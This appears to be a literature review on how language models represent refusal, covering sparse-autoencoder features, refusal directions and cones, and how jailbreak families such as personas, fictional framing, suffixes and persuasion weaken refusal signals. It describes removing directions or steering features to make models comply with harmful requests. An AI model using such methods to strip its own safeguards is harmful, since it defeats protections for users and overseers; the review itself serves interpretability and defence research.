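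The SAE defence produced real gains, but a simple prompt reminder to behave responsibly raised Llama's score on the twelve attacks to 77.3 with almost no loss of ability. The SAE defence could reach much higher scores only with a larger loss of ability, mainly at following instructions. The results are more useful as evidence that the selected features affect refusal than as an argument for using this defence.

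Assogba and colleagues then looked at the descriptions of the top 25 features in Llama. These are some of them, with the average strengths the researchers reported:

| Automatic description, shortened | Plain harmful request | Same request in a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Legal issues around free speech and assembly | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| Web links or citations | 11.1 | Silent |
| Music artists and their accomplishments | 11.0 | Silent |
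| Health-conscious beverage options | 10.9 | Silent |
| Java classes for input and output | 10.9 | Silent |
| None available | 10.8 | Silent |
| Interest or involvement in activities | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Effects of business and technology on work | 12.6 | 2.4 |

All 25 features were weaker in the jailbreaks, and 19 never fired there. Almost none of the descriptions would lead a reader to expect this. Four features had no description because no activating texts were on record. The researchers also tried a second automatic method, which describes features with structured patterns. It gave a similar description of the free speech feature, but found no pattern for the music feature and gave "any text" for the web links feature. The researchers also read the passages behind the music label themselves, and found that many mentioned dangerous behaviour, harm or other sensitive topics. The automatic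 description captured the subject of the passages but missed what may have connected them to harmful requests.

The 19 silent features also have suspiciously similar strengths, each averaging between 10.7 and 11.2 on plain requests. This may be because they only just cross the level at which the SAE counts a feature as active. If so, they may be responding only weakly to harmful requests, and descriptions based on the passages that activate them most strongly would have little to do with these weak responses.

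### Why a badly labelled feature can still work

Steering many features at once can change refusal even if no single feature is about refusal. Assogba and colleagues show that their whole intervention is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, W_d\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ lists the average difference for every feature, $m$ keeps the selected features and sets the rest to zero, and $W_d$ adds the selected features' contributions together into an ordinary activation, so the model receives only their total.

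Suppose the first coordinate of a two-number activation raises refusal and the second distinguishes music from drinks. A music feature might add (0.6, 0.8) and a drinks feature (0.6, −0.8). Each feature's larger component is its topic, so "music" and "drinks" are reasonable labels. Adding both features gives (1.2, 0), because the topic components cancel and the refusal components add up. Effective steering in this study often needed tens or hundreds of features, so this kind of cancellation could easily occur.

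Alternatively, the drinks feature may contribute nothing, and other features may produce the whole effect. Assogba and colleagues did not steer the 25 features one at a time, so their results can't show whether this is the case. They deliberately ignored the descriptions when selecting features, and concluded that interpreting single features as explanations of behaviour "remains quite challenging".

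### Tracing features to a refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose features by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they first took the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each one mattered for the first token of the answer, which in a refusal is typically "I". For a feature with strength $f_i$, the estimate is roughly

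$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\bigl(f_i^{\,\text{ablated}} - f_i\bigr)$$

where $m$ measures how far the model prefers a compliant first token to "I", and $f_i^{\,\text{ablated}}$ is the feature's strength once the refusal direction is gone. The researchers kept the 20 features with the largest effects and multiplied their strengths by a negative number while the model answered. This made the models comply with harmful requests more often than most other ways of choosing features did.

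The first step matters because a feature's effect on one token is a noisy measure of its role in refusal. Without this step, the top features in Gemma often concerned "creativity" or "programming syntax". But the step also limits the search to features that resemble a refusal direction the researchers already had. They selected features on the same prompts they used for evaluation, so the experiment shows that the features affect refusals on those prompts, but not how well the selection generalises.

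Yeo and colleagues repeated their search for features for each of seven kinds of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. They labelled the features that appeared for all seven as the refusal group (seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest as the harm group. When they reversed the harm features, activity in the refusal group fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing much larger random sets of features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This supports the idea that signals for particular harms feed into a shared signal for refusal.

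The name "refusal" is still partly an assumption, because a feature for danger in general would also appear for all seven kinds of harm. The two groups were also nearly equal in their similarity to the refusal direction, at 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features. Many descriptions in the refusal group fit the name because they mention caution or the need for approval, but one of the Llama features the researchers list has a description about advertising. The researchers warn that automatic descriptions can be "spurious or non-causal", so they tested the features' effects before reading the descriptions.

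They also compared successful disguised requests with plainer rewordings, written by GPT-4o, that the models refused. The refusal features were 73% weaker in the disguised versions for Gemma and 40% weaker for Llama. For disguises that failed, the reductions were only 18% and 10%. One successful prompt asked about breaking into an account "in a theoretical and hypothetical manner". Its plain version also said "illegally hack", so the two prompts differed both in framing and in how openly they stated the goal.

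An experiment with suffixes isolates the framing better, because the original request stays the same. In one example from Gemma, activity in the refusal group dropped sharply at the word "fictional" in the suffix. The full suffixes reduced activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, where the words responsible were harder to interpret. This suggests that a fictional setting can weaken refusal features, though it doesn't identify a feature for fiction.

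A final experiment helps clarify what the refusal label means. Yeo and colleagues trained one probe on the refusal features and another on full activations, using plain prompts, then tested both on a mixture of plain harmful requests and disguised ones that had succeeded. In Gemma, the refusal-feature probe scored 0.86 and the full-activation probe scored 0.68. But they write that a good probe should classify the successful jailbreaks as harmless, so a high score apparently means that the probe reproduces the model's error. On that reading, the full-activation probe in Llama, which scored 0.03 on the disguised requests, classified about 97% of them as harmful and would have been the better attack detector. The label "refusal" seems to fit the features, and for that reason they may be only weakly active when an attack works.

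Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, asked which early features could push a borderline request over into refusal. They measured the projection $s$ on the refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature at layer 5, they then calculated how fast $s$ would rise if they added a little of that feature's direction $d_i$:

$$g_i = d_i^{\top}\, \nabla_x s$$

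They tried this on three harmless prompts. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the features with the largest values had descriptions about sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The descriptions of the most negative features included greetings and farewells. This shows that representing the hug as sexual would have pushed the model towards refusing, but not that the model represented it that way, because the value of $g_i$ doesn't depend on whether feature $i$ is active.

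The researchers then added single features to the prompt's activations, and the resulting refusals matched the labels. With an "infectious disease" feature added, the model declined a question about a laboratory experiment because of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal. A commenter objected that models often decide to refuse first and make up a reason later. One author agreed that this happens, but replied that these reasons did match the added features. This supports the labels fairly well, because a general push towards refusal would not explain why the reason changed with the feature.

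Some labels needed correcting by hand. The automatic description of one feature was about protests and law enforcement, but Lee and colleagues found that it fired most strongly after words related to death. They used only three prompts, which one author calls "very cherry-picked" in the comments. The same author says that the method probably doesn't give readable features when a prompt is far from the border of refusal.

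### Looking for features that a jailbreak has silenced

Searching only the features active on a successful jailbreak misses any that should have fired but didn't. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (October 2026), Swain and Dutta try to find such features using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. About 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt. Most of these are irrelevant to the prompt, but Swain and Dutta argue that others are relevant and that active features suppress them.

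They first look for features that are stronger on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and keep the best 50. They then set each to zero on refused prompts and record how often the model complies. Features that pass this test get a score for counterfactual activation potential (CAP):

$$\text{CAP} = z_\alpha \cdot z_\gamma \cdot \text{SC}$$

The term $z_\alpha$ measures how closely the model's activations match the pattern that triggers the feature, and $z_\gamma$ measures how strongly other active features suppress it, both relative to the average feature that passed. Safety criticality (SC) is the share of refusals that turned into compliance when the researchers removed the feature.

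In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, 78% to 100% of the candidate features reversed at least one refusal when removed individually. One reversal is a low threshold, but the strongest feature in Gemma 3 4B reversed 82.5% of refusals. Swain and Dutta also used PAIR to reframe refused requests as fiction, technical documentation or education until the model complied. Of the ten features they tested in Qwen3 8B, six became weaker and four became stronger. One feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while the suppression on it more than tripled.

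The best evidence for suppression comes from an experiment that did not change the prompt. The researchers multiplied the strength of the suppressing features by eight, which reduced the target feature by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into compliance. Doing the same to random features from the same layers turned only 5% of refusals into compliance. Restoring refusal is much harder. In Gemma 2 2B, returning a single feature to its original strength brought back refusal in 27 of 182 successful jailbreaks, so refusal probably depends on several features together.

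The CAP score is less convincing. Swain and Dutta say that it is high only when all three terms are high, but two negative numbers also have a positive product. In Gemma 3 4B, the highest-scoring feature in the PAIR comparison had negative (below-average) values for both $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$. Four features with higher scores are missing from that comparison. The first term also measures a feature's activation after the suppressing features have changed it. If other parts of the model push a feature up by 10 and its suppressors push it down by 4, the measured match is 6, so the terms do not fully separate what raises the feature from what suppresses it.

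The paired comparison by Assogba and colleagues can also find features that stop activating, as 19 of their 25 did in jailbreaks. Swain and Dutta add evidence about why a feature stops activating.

They also labelled ten features in Gemma 2 2B in a different way, by giving the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash the answers from before and after each feature was removed and asking what role the feature played. This avoids irrelevant descriptions like "beverage options", because the labels come from changes in behaviour. But they showed Gemini the requests that a feature helps to block, which may differ from the patterns that activate it.

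One of the ten labels concerns framing, but the feature does not appear to behave as labelled. Gemini called it a "Social Manipulation / Deception Detector", and according to the longer description, it detects creative and indirect framings of harmful content. It should therefore have become stronger when PAIR reframed plain requests as stories or documentation, but its average strength fell from 15.8 to 2.9. Other features may have suppressed it, as Swain and Dutta would expect, but a feature that weakens when PAIR reframes requests is not a dependable detector of indirect framing.

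### What a role-play label should predict

If a feature is labelled "recognises role-play", it should also fire on role-play prompts that nobody used to find it. For example, it should fire on "You are a pirate", "answer as a pirate would" and "write the pirate's next line", and on similar prompts about a doctor or a grandmother, because all of them assign a persona. If it fires on only one wording, the label should name that wording.

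The feature should also not activate on prompts that only resemble role-play or jailbreaks. A history of the theatre mentions roles and actors without asking the model to play anyone, and a question about how ChatGPT works contains the word "ChatGPT", which is common in jailbreaks. Researchers need to choose these examples deliberately, since a random sample of harmless prompts will contain few of them.

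Harmless role-play is the most informative test for a framing label. If a feature doesn't activate on a request for a bedtime story told by a pirate, but does activate on a harmful request in a pirate's voice, it responds to the combination of role-play and harm, unless it also activates on harmful requests without a persona, in which case it probably tracks harm.

Finally, editing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the way the researcher predicted. Weakening a role-play feature, for example, should make the bedtime story sound less like a pirate. If the voice stays the same and only refusals change, "role-play" is the wrong label. The researcher also needs to change random features by the same amount for comparison.

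Two complications make edits harder to interpret. Removing one feature may have no effect if other features have the same function. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, therefore search for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. An edit may also have effects that the label doesn't describe. When O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened features linked to refusal, the model became more resistant to jailbreaks but performed worse on several general benchmarks, so those features presumably affect more than refusal.

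The four main studies ran some of these tests, though usually on groups of features and not on individual labels:

| Study | Paraphrases | Near misses | Harmless role-play or fiction | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues | Tested the defence on rewritten attacks, but not the labels | Measured refusals of harmless prompts after steering, but not when features fire | No | Steered the selected features together |
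| Yeo and colleagues | Compared disguised and plain wordings for groups of features | Ordinary harmless instructions only | No | Edited groups of features, with random sets for comparison |
| Lee and colleagues | No | No | No | Added single features, and the refusals matched the labels |
| Swain and Dutta | Compared refused requests with PAIR rewrites | Used harmless prompts to select features | No separate test | Removed single features, but took the labels from the same removals |

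Lee and colleagues come closest to testing individual labels, but their labels are for topics such as disease and fraud. Nobody in these studies checked whether a feature labelled as role-play also fires when a child asks for a story.

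## Does refusal have one direction or many?

If refusal depended on only one direction, there would be little room for sub-features. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control refusal, while later papers report several. Much of this seeming disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that a single direction can control refusal, the second is that several different directions can each do so, and the third and most ambitious is that several directions carry different meanings, such as "this is illegal" or "I don't know". All three can be true of the same model, but only the third directly supports the idea of sub-features.

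### How many signals can feed one output

Suppose one number in the middle of a model, $a$, tracks whether a request is illegal, and another, $b$, tracks whether it is dangerous. A later layer adds them up:

$$s = a + b$$

The model refuses when $s$ is at least 3. A question about building a bomb gives $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, so $s$ is 4 and the model refuses. Setting either number to zero lowers $s$ to 2, and the model answers. Both numbers start at zero on a harmless request, and adding 3 to either one makes the model refuse. So $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions that each control refusal on these requests, but $s$ is a single direction at a later layer that controls it completely.

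If you only counted refusals of bomb questions, you couldn't tell $a$ and $b$ apart. Their meanings matter when a request gives them different values. A request for a pirated film might give $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, so removing $b$ would change nothing, while removing $a$ or $s$ would stop the refusal. Real models are much less tidy, but the example shows why counting directions and finding out what they mean are separate tasks.

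### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues started from a random vector and improved it with gradient descent, aiming for much the same properties that Arditi and colleagues had used to choose among candidates made by subtracting average activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the optimised vectors were about as good at stopping refusal as the difference in means, and did less damage. Removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised vector lowered it only to 51.4.

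The researchers then looked for whole regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every mixture of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which no vector has a negative weight:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The cone formed by the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(1, -1)$. The weights can't be negative because subtracting one vector could work against the others. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They report cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

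The figure of five depends on how weak a direction one is willing to accept, so it is not a count of separate mechanisms. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models, and results for Gemma 2 2B got much worse beyond four dimensions. The addition example would also produce a cone, since any mixture of $a$ and $b$ with positive weights raises $s$.

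To check whether perpendicular directions affect each other, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, then removed one of the two and measured the other. In later layers, the other became weaker too. They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ pass it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer $l$ under study:

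$$\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, r\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\bigr), \qquad \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, v\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v\bigr)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation with $v$ removed throughout the network. Penalising violations of this condition during the search yielded several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Removing each new direction stopped fewer refusals than removing the last, but always far more than removing a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference in means.

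This is good evidence that different directions can each control refusal, but weaker evidence that they have different functions. The researchers enforced independence only at the last token of harmful prompts, and they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they list as a limitation. No experiment identifies a concept for any of the directions, though the researchers write that they correspond to "distinct underlying concepts".

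They also tested whether a prompt could weaken one of these directions without edits to the activations. The suffixes they optimised for this did weaken it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the optimisation also rewarded suffixes for producing an agreeable opening, which could explain some or all of the jailbreaks.

### How many dimensions it takes to control refusal

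Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* how many directions must be used at once to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably causes and suppresses it. Adding dimensions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. An intervention counts as successful only if the answer also stays coherent.

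One study examined two kinds of refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For safety refusal, it compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For what it calls refusal in general contexts, it compared refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. It then extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set of differences.

One direction was enough to control safety refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones, and using more directions helped little. These results held even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. However, a forum post, *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, reports that in some recent models, removing one direction did not stop refusals but removing several did. The result may therefore depend on the model or on the method used to find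 the direction.

Wang and colleagues also found that different extraction methods, three in Qwen and two in Llama, gave directions with comparable control. They take this as agreement with Wollschläger and colleagues, but the directions may be similar, and the paper doesn't report the angles between them. Of the two methods that worked in both models, one averages the differences and the other uses singular value decomposition without centring, which gives nearly the same vector when the differences have a large part in common. The independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that refusal has more than one direction.

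For refusal in general contexts, removing even five directions had little effect in Llama. In Qwen, it changed some refusals but also made the answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer structure. However, removing the five directions also failed to stop Llama from refusing plain harmful requests, although removing the single safety direction does stop it. The search had therefore missed at least one effective direction, and it could have missed one for general refusal too. It used activations at the end of finished replies, which may reflect how a refusal reads more than what led to it.

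A cross-test gives better evidence that safety refusals differ from instructed ones. Removing the safety direction had little effect on refusals when the prompt told the model to refuse every request. That is not very surprising, because a model that declines to explain nuclear fusion under such a prompt is following the instruction rather than reacting to a harmful request. So the finding that one direction is enough applies to refusals triggered by safety training, not to everything that looks like a refusal.

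### Directions for different reasons to refuse

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looks for separate directions behind different reasons for refusing. It covers eleven categories of request from four datasets. Some requests are harmful, such as those for help with crime. Others are incomplete, have no definite answer, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a human being. The researchers compared 32 prompts from each category with 32 harmless ones in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

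The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Directions computed from different samples of the same category usually had a similarity of at least 0.95, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

The choice of dataset may explain some of the differences between refusal directions. WildGuardMix supplied the harmless prompts for nearly every category, as well as the harmful prompts for the general safety direction. That direction had similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 with the four non-safety categories, which came from another dataset, CoCoNot. A safety direction built from CoCoNot's harmful prompts had similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 with the same four. The CoCoNot directions therefore probably reflect how that dataset differs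 from WildGuardMix, in addition to anything they capture about refusal.

Under strong steering, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Almost any two directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything, so these rates are weak evidence for the single control knob the paper describes. At a moderate strength, the direction for unqualified professional advice made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless requests, compared with 38% for the direction from requests that treat the model as human, although both made it refuse at least 95% of harmful requests.

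What did change was the reason the model gave. The researchers steered each model on 25 harmful requests per direction, all of which it already refused, and used a language model to classify the answers. These are the most common types for some of the directions:

| Prompts used to find the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as human | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
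| Need an ability it lacks | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Have no definite answer | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Are incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Ask for help with crime | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |

The first four rows are the informative ones, because safety is the expected reason for declining a harmful request anyway. These rows fit the claim about meanings well in Gemma but less well in the other two models. The direction for treating the model as human made Gemma mention its own limits, while the other two models mentioned safety. The direction for incomplete requests often made Qwen stop refusing.

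To check that the directions didn't just reflect subject matter, the researchers rewrote the harmful prompts behind some of them to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then built new directions from the rewritten prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that mentioned its abilities or identity rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting them as unclear requests had no such effect (14 before and 11 after). The reason for refusal can therefore change while the topic stays the same, though not in every case.

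The results of removing directions were more mixed. Removing a single safety direction stopped nearly all of Gemma's refusals of the crime and hate speech requests in the test, but Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the four non-safety categories. This is like removing $b$ when a refusal depends on $a$. Yet removing the directions built from individual categories stopped few refusals even in their own categories. The results depend heavily on how the prompts are selected. In the appendix, two directions built from equal numbers of WildGuardMix prompts, selected in different ways, reversed 75.8% and 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. A category's direction can therefore fail because the researchers estimated it badly, rather than because refusal has a separate mechanism for that category.

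The paper also reports that a direction mixing all eleven categories reversed 81.1% of Gemma's refusals, and presents this as evidence of a shared core. According to the appendix, that figure comes from the best of five runs with specially filtered prompts. Simpler mixtures averaged 43% to 46%.

Sparse autoencoders may explain what the categories have in common. For each category, the researchers took the 1,000 top-ranked refusal features out of 16,384. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. They interpret these as a shared core and the rest as specific to certain topics or styles of refusal. However, the overlap may be an artifact of the ranking. Few features are active at any one token, so many of the 1,000 may barely differ between refused and answered prompts. If many of them tied at zero, the way the software orders ties could put the same features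 in every list.

Steering with just ten features per category also raised refusal, while random features had much weaker effects, so at least the top-ranked features in each list affect refusal. Their meanings are less certain, since one feature's label changed from harmful public messages to unsupported media formats when the researchers used only CoCoNot instead of all the datasets.

### Refusing because of ignorance or because of harm

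Matched prompts allow a cleaner comparison. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four similar prompts. One prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for a real private individual's number, which it shouldn't reveal. The other two are close rewordings that the model can answer. Subtracting the model's activations on each answerable prompt from those on its counterpart gives one direction for knowledge refusal and one for safety refusal.

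The researchers used three chat models and a version of each fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. This is much higher than many of the similarities between safety and non-safety categories in the previous study, perhaps because the prompts matched more closely.

Son and colleagues then split each direction into a common part, halfway between the two, and a remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39, where the full direction has a length of 1. These numbers follow directly from the cosine similarity $c$:

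$$\text{common} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

They are therefore the same result in another form, not extra evidence for a shared mechanism. Probes provide a separate test. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal overlap but are not identical.

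The remainder for knowledge refusal became prominent only in the last layers. In those layers, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two types separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. The order is less certain than this suggests, because the lopsided probe results were already present in early layers, which means some information about the type of refusal exists well before the model selects its wording.

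Adding either full direction generally made the further-trained models refuse more of the answerable prompts, though the effect was small in Gemma. Adding only a remainder changed the explanation, with the knowledge remainder leading to answers about missing information and the safety remainder to answers about harm. The paper shows this for only one matched pair of prompts, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Son and colleagues also caution that the remainder need not be an independent causal mechanism. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post about directions for two categories of harm, also says its results can't yet prove that geometrically distinct components have different causes.

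This and the Gemma results in the study of eleven categories make it fairly likely that some directions carry information about the reasons for refusing, but it is less clear that they help cause the refusal. A direction could change the stated reason from "that would be illegal" to "I don't have that information" after the refusal is already determined.

### What this means for role-play and hypothetical framing

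These studies mostly divide refusals by what the user asks for or by the reason the model gives. A role-play or hypothetical sub-feature would respond to how the user presents the request. None of the four studies compares the same harmful request with and without a persona or story. The WildGuardMix prompts in the study of eleven categories, for example, are all non-adversarial. The suffixes used by Wollschläger and colleagues are the main exception, but they belong to another jailbreak family.

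The closest category to role-play is requests that treat the model as human, such as "Why did you hit me?" Both treat the model as something it isn't, but this question presupposes that the model has a body, whereas a role-play prompt tells it to speak as someone else. Steering Gemma along the direction for this category also made it insist that it was an AI, which is roughly the opposite of the intended effect of a role-play attack. Nobody tested whether personas activate the direction.

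Control by a single direction doesn't count against framing sub-features either. Suppose the earlier example has a third number, $c$, that tracks a fictional setting and lowers refusal:

$$s = a + b - c$$

The bomb question still has $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, but placing it in a story gives $c = 2$. The total falls to 2, and the model answers. Adding or removing $s$ would still control refusal completely. Comparing plain harmful and harmless requests would give the direction $(2, 2, 0)$, which has no $c$ component. A study could find one direction that controls every refusal in its test and still miss the signal that makes a fictional jailbreak work.

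Finding more refusal directions wouldn't help unless someone also tested what those directions respond to. Pan and colleagues' experiment, which removed the component linked to PAIR prompts, is more relevant to framing than any count of directions.

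## Do different jailbreak families work through different internal features?

Different jailbreak families probably work through partly different internal features. Jailbreaks from different families shift a model's activations in overlapping ways, and reversing the shift from one family stops most attacks from the others. But probes trained to predict which attacks will succeed often fail on jailbreak methods absent from their training data, and persuasion seems to lower the model's internal harm signal more often than optimised suffixes do. These results come from different kinds of measurement, so they conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest.

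### Reversing one attack with another's vector

For *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful questions. They ran each question through a model both on its own and inside a jailbreak, and recorded the activations at the end of the instruction in a middle layer. The vector $v_j$ is the average difference between the two sets of activations for jailbreak type $j$. Both versions contain the same question, so much of its content cancels out and $v_j$ mostly describes what the jailbreak adds. They computed these vectors for the types that worked well on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B, four chat models that are fairly easy to jailbreak. These types included an "evil confidant" persona, a required opening for the response, a ban on apologies and optimised suffixes.

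The researchers then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations as it answered. The success rate fell from 100% to an average of between 0% and 14% across all types, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to between 57% and 71%, partly because it garbled some answers. The suffix vector stopped every attack in the three models where they tested it, although the suffixes differ from prompt to prompt.

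Adding the vectors instead of subtracting them produced harmful answers to plain harmful questions 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) later extended the study to three Llama models that resist most of these attacks. Subtracting the vectors again stopped the few types of jailbreak that worked on these models.

Ball and colleagues conclude that the different jailbreak types share an underlying mechanism. However, subtracting one attack's vector could reverse another attack even if the two shared only their effect on refusal. In a variant of the last section's example, the model refuses when $s = h - c$ is at least 3, where $h$ tracks harm and $c$ tracks a fictional setting. A plain harmful request has $h = 4$ and $c = 0$. A persona attack lowers $h$ to 2, and a story attack raises $c$ to 2. Either one reduces $s$ to 2, so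 the model answers. The two vectors, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, are perpendicular, but subtracting the persona vector from the story attack raises $h$ to 6 and $s$ to 4, so the model refuses again.

The similarity between the vectors is better evidence for a shared mechanism. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. For a rough sense of what this means, suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a common part $m$ and a part $u_j$ found only in its own type, with all of these parts perpendicular to each other:

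$$v_j = m + u_j, \qquad \cos(v_i, v_j) = \lVert m \rVert^2$$

In this simplified picture, about half to two thirds of each vector's squared length comes from the common part, and the rest is specific to one type of jailbreak. The activation shifts from individual prompts also clustered by type, and in the Vicuna models, related types tended to lie near each other.

Some of what the jailbreak vectors share may come from the format of the prompts. Most of the jailbreaks add instructions around the question, which could shift activations in a similar way even if they had no effect on refusal. As controls, Ball and colleagues used an unrelated happiness vector and a vector for translation into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, but neither involves extra instructions. A closer control would add a harmless instruction to the same question,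 such as the one prompt in their collection whose only instruction is to begin the answer with "Hello!"

### Whether jailbreaks hide the harm

Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks share a mechanism of weakening the model's harm signal. They built a harm vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, then measured its similarity to the jailbreaks' activations at the end of the instruction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks were less similar to the vector than plain harmful questions were. The difference was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

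The size of the drop did not match how well an attack worked. Placing the harmful question among several poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of questions in Vicuna 13B. The evil confidant persona produced a fairly small drop in Qwen but worked on 97% of questions. In the 2026 version, removing the harm direction from the jailbreak vectors made them only slightly less similar to each other, so they must have something else in common.

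It is also unclear whether this vector measures harm. Ball and colleagues took it from activations at the tag that marks the end of the instruction, which is part of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template group mostly by whether the model refuses, so a low score there might only show that the model was about to comply. Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all tokens and got similar but mostly weaker results. They describe this part of their work as correlational.

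Zhao and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by measuring harm at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last assistant-start token. Their harm score compares an activation with the average activation for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones, across all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\bigr) - \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

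A positive score means the prompt looks more like the harmful ones. The refusal score works the same way but uses the averages for refused and accepted prompts.

The researchers compared optimised suffixes, persuasion and ready-made jailbreak templates. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion could make the harm score negative as well. Zhao and colleagues don't say which model this comparison comes from, but they also used the sign of the harm score to classify successful jailbreaks in three models. The results show how often the harm signal survived each attack:

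| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Suffixes left the harm score positive in nearly every case, so they seem to lower refusal without hiding the harm. Results for the other jailbreak families depend more on the model. Persuasion lowered the harm score below zero for most successful prompts in Llama 2, but for only a quarter of them in Qwen 2, where templates did so more often than persuasion.

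A suffix leaves the original request intact, whereas persuasion rewrites it. Some persuasive versions may have a lower harm score because their wording is milder, and others because the model fails to recognise a harmful request. The score alone can't distinguish the two. Having people rate how harmful each rewritten prompt is would make the comparison fairer.

Zhao and colleagues also subtracted the directions in their steering test, where "Certainly" means that a prompt could cause harm. On harmful prompts, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. On harmless prompts, subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if that direction simply pushes the answer towards "No". Such a push could mask any harm information in the refusal direction, so the test can't rule out that the direction contains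 some.

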